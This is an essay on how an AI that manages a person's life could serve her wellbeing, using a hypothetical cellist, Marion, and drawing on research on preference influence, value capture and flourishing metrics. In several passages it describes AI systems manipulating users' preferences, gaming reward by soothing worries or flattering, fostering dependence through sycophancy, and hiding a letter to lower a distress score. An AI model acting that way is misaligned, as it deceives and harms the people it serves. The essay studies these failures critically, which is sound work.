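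The classic study of life without work was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their team published it in 1933. About three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief. Although the men had more free time than ever, they did less with it. They walked slowly, often stopped in the street, and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Loans from the village library fell by about half in two years, even though borrowing had become free.

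The people of Marienthal, often cited as proof that people do badly without work, had also lost their income. When the researchers sorted families by how they were coping, the families they called "unbroken" averaged 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, and the most apathetic averaged 19. Villagers could also lose their relief for doing casual work, which discouraged some of the activity that might have helped them. And they lived in a society that expected grown men to have jobs.

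Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found good evidence that this expectation matters. They followed Germans into retirement and found that people who had been unemployed for a long time became considerably more satisfied with their lives, while people who had been employed stayed about as satisfied as before. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, but once they retired, nobody expected them to have one. In Marion's world, where nobody needs to work, that source of unhappiness might disappear.

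Poverty and stigma don't explain everything, however. Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, and others received about the same amount of money without working. The work improved people's psychological wellbeing considerably more than the money alone did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to carry on for a while without pay. This is better evidence than Marienthal that having something to do is good for people. But the refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so the experiment compared a job with enforced idleness. Marion would have a workshop, a library and a train to wherever she liked.

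Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield (2021) found in a survey of 21,736 Americans that wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and began to fall after about five. The people with the most free time may have differed in other ways, such as being out of work or ill, so the researchers also ran experiments. Participants who imagined having seven free hours a day expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, mainly because they would feel unproductive. The difference disappeared when they imagined spending the time with other people or on something like exercise or a hobby. However, they were imagining this as people who were still needed for other things, which Marion would not be.

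## Can an AI serve a person's wellbeing without deciding what it consists in?

Philosophers disagree about what is good for Marion, and the people building her AI have to build it before that dispute is settled. Even if they design it to serve her own view of her good, they can't stay out of the dispute, because her view can change. At fifty-three she wants to mend cellos, and at sixty-three, after ten years of direction, she may not. The AI's makers would have to decide which view it should serve, and whether it may change her view to one that is easier to serve.

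An AI that plans ahead has to rank the possible results. Developers often supply the ranking with a *reward function*, which gives every result a number, and train the AI to get as high a total as it can. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that this treats a person's preferences as fixed. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. She can score the same event differently in different states, and the AI's actions can change her state. So before we can add up the score for ten years of Marion's life, we have to decide which of her cognitive states to use for the scoring.

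### Which Marion keeps the score?

Suppose Marion scores each day as she lives it, so that the AI aims at her momentary satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later exposure at +100. After two exposures his scores add up to zero, and from the third onwards the total is higher than if the AI had left him alone.

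They also prove a general result for cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If her average score after the change would be higher than the best average she could have without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, because the daily gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss. If weaning Marion off her workshop caused her 60 points of unhappiness in all and raised her score by a tenth of a point every day afterwards, the gain would make up for the loss in 600 days.

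An AI that plans for shorter periods has less scope to change people, but it still isn't safe. A system that looks only one step ahead will offer people clickbait, because it counts the click but not the disappointment that follows.

The AI could instead follow the preferences that Marion states at fifty-three and judge every later year by them. This can trap her, even though it seems to give the AI no reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them without it.

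Stated preferences can also lead an AI to change the person who stated them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and he finds he hates it. The AI keeps pushing, because the Derek who set its goal would have approved.

People often judge their lives better in hindsight, but if Marion scores everything only at the end, the AI can do anything to her along the way as long as she ends up approving. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The AI learns that soothing her worries about her health is easier than changing her diet, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles scoring at the end, since people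 rate an answer after reading it, and a chatbot can earn a good rating with flattery or by leaving something out.

The last option is to choose one standard, such as an index of flourishing, and keep to it whatever Marion thinks at the time. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the standard leads to good behaviour, but somebody has to choose it. A fixed standard also doesn't rule out Derek's problem, because the life that scores best may turn Marion into someone who can't stand it.

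An AI can't tell from the scores alone which changes in a person are improvements. Suppose Bob dreads opera rather than conspiracy theories. He is miserable on his first evening, which scores −100, but he loves every performance after that. The scores are the same as in the conspiracy theory example, yet many people would think the AI had done him a favour.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets and find that each either rewards unwelcome influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. One of their proposals is that an AI should act only if every version of the person it could bring about would like the results at least as much as those of doing nothing. Ending Marion's migraines comes close to passing, but it might fail on a strict reading, because a persuasive enough AI could convince her that they were religious visions, and that version of her would object to the cure. Replacement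 fails because the Marion who loves her work would object. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes.

These results come from mathematics and invented cases, not from experiments on people. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### A better score and a worse life

Developers could avoid asking which Marion to serve by giving the AI something simple to improve. Suppose Marion rates her distress from 0 to 10 every evening, and her AI tries to lower the rating and save her as many minutes as it can. With invented figures, her life might change like this:

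| What the AI has taken over | Average distress | Minutes saved a week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 0 |
| Her pain, paperwork and laundry | 2.0 | 600 |
| Her repairs as well | 1.2 | 2,400 |
| Her Thursdays with her father as well | 0.5 | 2,640 |
| Her brother's letter as well, which it files where she won't see it | 0.0 | 2,670 |

The AI does her a lot of good at the first step. After that, both numbers keep improving while she loses her work, her evenings with her father and perhaps her brother.

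Hedonists as well as objective list theorists could say that her life got worse once the machines took over the repairs, because she enjoyed mending the cello. The distress rating leaves out that enjoyment, and the count of minutes gives an hour at the bench the same weight as an hour on hold to the insurer. Saving her an hour is good for her only if she has something better to do with it. The developers could add a rating for enjoyment, but the AI might then score highest by flattering her.

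Something like this may already happen with chatbots. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a study by Ibrahim and others in which people used chatbots for three weeks. The chatbots varied in how sycophantic they were, meaning how much they told people what they wanted to hear. People who used the more sycophantic ones ended up less satisfied with seeing people in person and more likely to come back to the chatbot. A company that measured only how often people came back would have counted this as a success.

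### When people adopt the measure

In the table, the AI has a poor target, but Marion still has her own values and could notice what she was losing. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about people adopting the target themselves. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) defines value capture as a process that begins with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings offer her an explicit version of them, usually simplified and often a number, and that version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own case. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes his shorter account from an interview: "the simplified version takes over".

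Nguyen tells the story of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners to meet their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Steps were the only one of the three that they had a number for.

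Rewards and punishments can't explain every case. The Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The United Nations committee that created it published it with a long report on how crude the ranking was. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the ranking, although nothing concrete depended on their position.

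A person can use a number without being captured by it. Nguyen might count his steps for a few months and then ask whether he feels better and moves more easily. If not, he can drop the target, because it was only a stand-in for health. Marion could similarly use her distress rating to find out which chair hurts her back. She would be captured if she began turning away difficult cellos because they worsened her evening score. She might still say she cared most about good work but judge each week by the score, which Nguyen calls "application capture".

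Value capture makes it harder to correct an AI by asking people what they want. Once Marion has adopted the distress rating as her own goal, she will sincerely tell the AI that it is doing well. Her stated preferences will agree with the AI's measure, but only because the measure produced them.

Value capture is often voluntary, and people may gain from it. Someone who has meant to exercise for years might be glad of a watch that reminds her to. Nguyen accepts that the benefits sometimes outweigh the loss. He objects that the available measures suit the institutions that made them, which need something easy to count and the same for everyone. This resembles Mill's point that a life, like a coat, has to fit the person, but an AI that knew Marion well could design a measure just for her. That would weaken Nguyen's objection, though she still would not have worked out for herself what she valued.

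### Letting people set the goal

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI that would help people flourish without telling them how to live. Its authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They think AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm. They compare it with psychology, which for most of the twentieth century studied mental illness and learned much less about what makes a life go well. A chatbot could likewise pass every safety test and still flatter its users or give them quick answers when they wanted to understand something.

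They add that preventing harm is not neutral, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Hardly anyone minds if an AI refuses to explain how to build a bomb. But the same AI might help make a factory farm more efficient, and some people think that is seriously wrong.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to stay safe and also to support flourishing in a "user-authored way". They describe the four main kinds of theory of wellbeing without choosing one, and would let people and communities choose the goals. Some might want an AI that just follows instructions, and others might ask for one that holds them to their long-term plans. The researchers also imagine a market in which independent organisations sell different sets of values for the same underlying model, so that a parent could buy one designed for teaching children at home.

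This is also their answer to the charge of paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises an AI to help her live up to her own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. A client likewise seeks a lawyer's judgement but keeps the final decision. If Marion asks her AI to remind her of the unanswered letter whenever she says she is too busy, its reminders are no more paternalistic than an alarm clock.

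The answer works well as long as Marion keeps wanting the guidance. Alice's case is harder because she authorised her AI to refuse her junk food and now wants to withdraw that authority. If the AI gives way, her earlier request was pointless, but if it refuses, it overrules an adult about what she eats. Laukkonen and colleagues raise this kind of conflict but leave open when an AI may resist what someone says she wants. They say less about consent that the AI has helped to produce, such as that of the converted Bob, who would gladly authorise more of the same.

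They report no experiment of their own, and they say that tests of whether AI helps people flourish mostly grade single answers. They want researchers to follow users for long periods to find out whether an AI builds their abilities or makes them dependent on it. In the meantime, a quick test would be whether the AI helps someone finish a task while teaching her to do it alone, or at least to supervise it expertly. That is a good test for an AI that teaches violin repair, but a poor one for an AI that deals with insurers, because Marion would be happy never to learn to do that herself.

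### Counting more than one thing

Ruan and colleagues pursue the same goal differently. They propose measuring flourishing in six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary) and judging AI systems by how much they improve it. Spiritual wellbeing includes meaning and purpose, with or without religion. Their index is a weighted average of the six scores, and they define the *return on flourishing* as the change in the index divided by the resources spent.

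Suppose a company gives the six dimensions equal weight, and a new AI system raises its workers' physical, emotional and financial wellbeing by 10 points each. It lowers their relational and spiritual wellbeing by 9 points each, leaving them with fewer friends and less sense of purpose, and has no effect on the planet. The index still rises by (30 − 18) ÷ 6 = 2 points. If the system cost £4 million, the return is half a point per million pounds.

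Ruan and colleagues foresee this problem and require more than a positive return. No important dimension may fall below a level agreed beforehand, and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold up under other reasonable weights and be at least as good as the feasible alternatives. Their example is a hypothetical company where AI raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, while workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business review might approve the system, but under their rules the company would have to redesign it.

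The safeguards would also catch some of what went wrong in Marion's table. Her lost Thursdays should show up as a fall in relational wellbeing, and her lost repairs might show up as a loss of purpose. But neither achievement nor autonomy has a dimension of its own, so if she stopped missing her work the index might record no loss at all. Ruan and colleagues would allow people to add dimensions, which brings back the dispute about what belongs on the list. (The health of the planet matters a great deal, but mostly not because of how well Marion's life goes for her.)

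This is still a proposal. Ruan and colleagues say that their equations are not estimates, that nobody has calibrated the weights, and that the framework has not been tested in the field. They warn against using the return as an AI's reward function without supervision, although they also propose adding flourishing to what AI systems optimise. Judging by the Human Development Index, companies that competed on the return might soon care more about the score than about their workers.

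Ruan and colleagues describe a related test, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which graded 28 models on seven dimensions. It combines the grades with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results, so grades of 90 and 10 give 30 rather than the ordinary average of 50. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning. These grades are for answers to questions, though, and an AI could write an excellent paragraph about friendship for someone who hasn't seen a friend in months.

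The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* defends imperfect measures of this kind. People have flourished without agreeing on a theory of flourishing, and nearly everyone accepts that close relationships, engaging work, a sense of growth and good feelings help. The essay recommends building on these while remembering that the measure only approximates wellbeing. This is sensible advice for telling a good AI tutor from a bad one, but it is less helpful when these goods conflict, as they do for Marion when the machine offers her an easier week and takes away her work.

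### What developers tell their models

Companies already have to give their AI systems some view of what is good for users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its assistant Claude, and the company uses it to shape the assistant. Claude is meant to care about people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and to respect their right to decide matters that are their own. It should not flatter people or try to make them depend on it. People may rely on it for some things, but it matters whether they would endorse this on reflection. One person who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another may be trying to learn. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it and also help them find support elsewhere.

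Endorsement on reflection is close to what an informed-desire theorist would recommend, and it has the same difficulty. After ten years of direction by the AI, Marion might think carefully about her dependence and endorse it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. In October 2025 the company added a section on real-world ties, which tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on them. Laukkonen and colleagues report that a December 2025 update also tells models to love humanity and to be curious and warm.

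Users have had some influence on these rules. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where the public disagreed with it, but rejected some suggestions, such as customised political content, because of the risks. Laukkonen and colleagues think such documents still need to specify which parts of wellbeing a model should support and how to weigh rival ideas of a good life.

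Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, and Anthropic says that Claude's writing may not always live up to the constitution. Anthropic has published its own tests of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of how far it tells people what they want to hear. These are serious dangers, but a model could pass every such test and still leave Marion with nothing to do. The disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues is more informative about dependence. Users tended to rate the risky conversations well, so a developer who trained a model on ratings alone could work against its own rules.

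### Four rules for Marion's AI

Marion's AI could *relieve by default*. It would treat her migraines and answer the insurer without being asked, and stop if she told it to. All the main theories of wellbeing support this for pain and drudgery, but the default shouldn't cover everything that hurts. She might want to keep her grief, so the AI should wait for her to ask for help with it. The default would also be wrong for someone who enjoys beating insurers, but she would only have to tell the AI once.

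The AI could also *ask before replacing* anything she values. Her answer may depend on whether it asks "Shall I save you three weeks?" or "Would you like to mend this one yourself?" The AI would also have to guess which activities to ask about, because answering a question about every task would be a new chore. And Marion may not know what she values. She might hand over Thursday's cooking without a thought and realise months later that it was why she went to her father's. To help her find out, the AI could cook for him for a month as a trial and then ask both of them whether they wanted to go on.

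After an AI has done things for a person for years, asking her what she wants is less informative, because her preferences may have shrunk to fit what she has. That is a reason to make sure she can still take back in practice what she has delegated. The AI could keep up the lease on her workshop, occasionally suggest a repair for her to do, and let each large delegation lapse after a year unless she renewed it. She would have to pay the rent and spend some time on this, and it would make no sense for laundry. It makes most sense where she would find it hard to start again, as with her work or choosing where to live.

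Finally, the AI could *treat learners differently from experts*. Zohar and colleagues suggest something similar, and the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues supports giving learners hints rather than answers. If Marion is stuck on a cello, the AI can tell her what to do, but it should probably let her apprentice try first. But people are experts in some things and beginners in others. Marion can judge a glued joint at a glance but has never had to choose a nursing home. An apprentice may also want to finish a violin by Friday and learn the method next week. If he is an adult, the AI should let him make that choice, but a child may not yet know what she would be giving up.

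### Is any design neutral?

Each of these rules relies on a contested view of wellbeing. If the AI relieves pain by default, its designers have assumed that pain is usually bad for people. If it asks first, they have assumed that Marion's choices matter, which a hedonist will deny unless asking makes her happier. If it keeps her options open, they have given weight to what she may want later, and if it holds back answers from an apprentice, they have assumed that skill is worth having. A strict perfectionist might say that the rules don't go far enough, and that the AI should refuse to mend the cello.

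Designers who dropped the rules would take a side too. An AI that did exactly what Marion said would put her present wishes ahead of her later ones, and one that did nothing would leave her with her migraines. Staying neutral is hard even for those who try. *The Gradient*'s essay says that we needn't define wellbeing, but then concludes that what ultimately matters is people's psychological experience. On that view, a man whose friends despised him would be no worse off for it if he never found out. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that no alignment can start from a "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any choice less than ideal or even harmful.

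Some designs can still be less partisan than others. Designers can prefer rules that more of the theories support, and rules that do little harm if the theory behind them is wrong. If hedonism is true, asking Marion about the cello wastes a few seconds. If choosing for herself is part of her wellbeing and the AI doesn't ask, she may lose a lot. This argument fails when asking her to decide would cause suffering. Deciding on her father's nursing home might make Marion suffer for years, so the AI should first find out whether she wants to make that decision.

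She could also test the rules by telling the AI to take over everything for good and never ask her again. If it agrees, she gets what she has chosen but loses the means of changing her mind. Refusing would overrule her to protect her freedom to choose. It could instead agree for a year at a time and ask her one question every spring. That would be a small imposition, but its designers would still have to defend it by arguing that her later wishes matter too, even though they can consult only the present Marion, who has told the AI not to ask.
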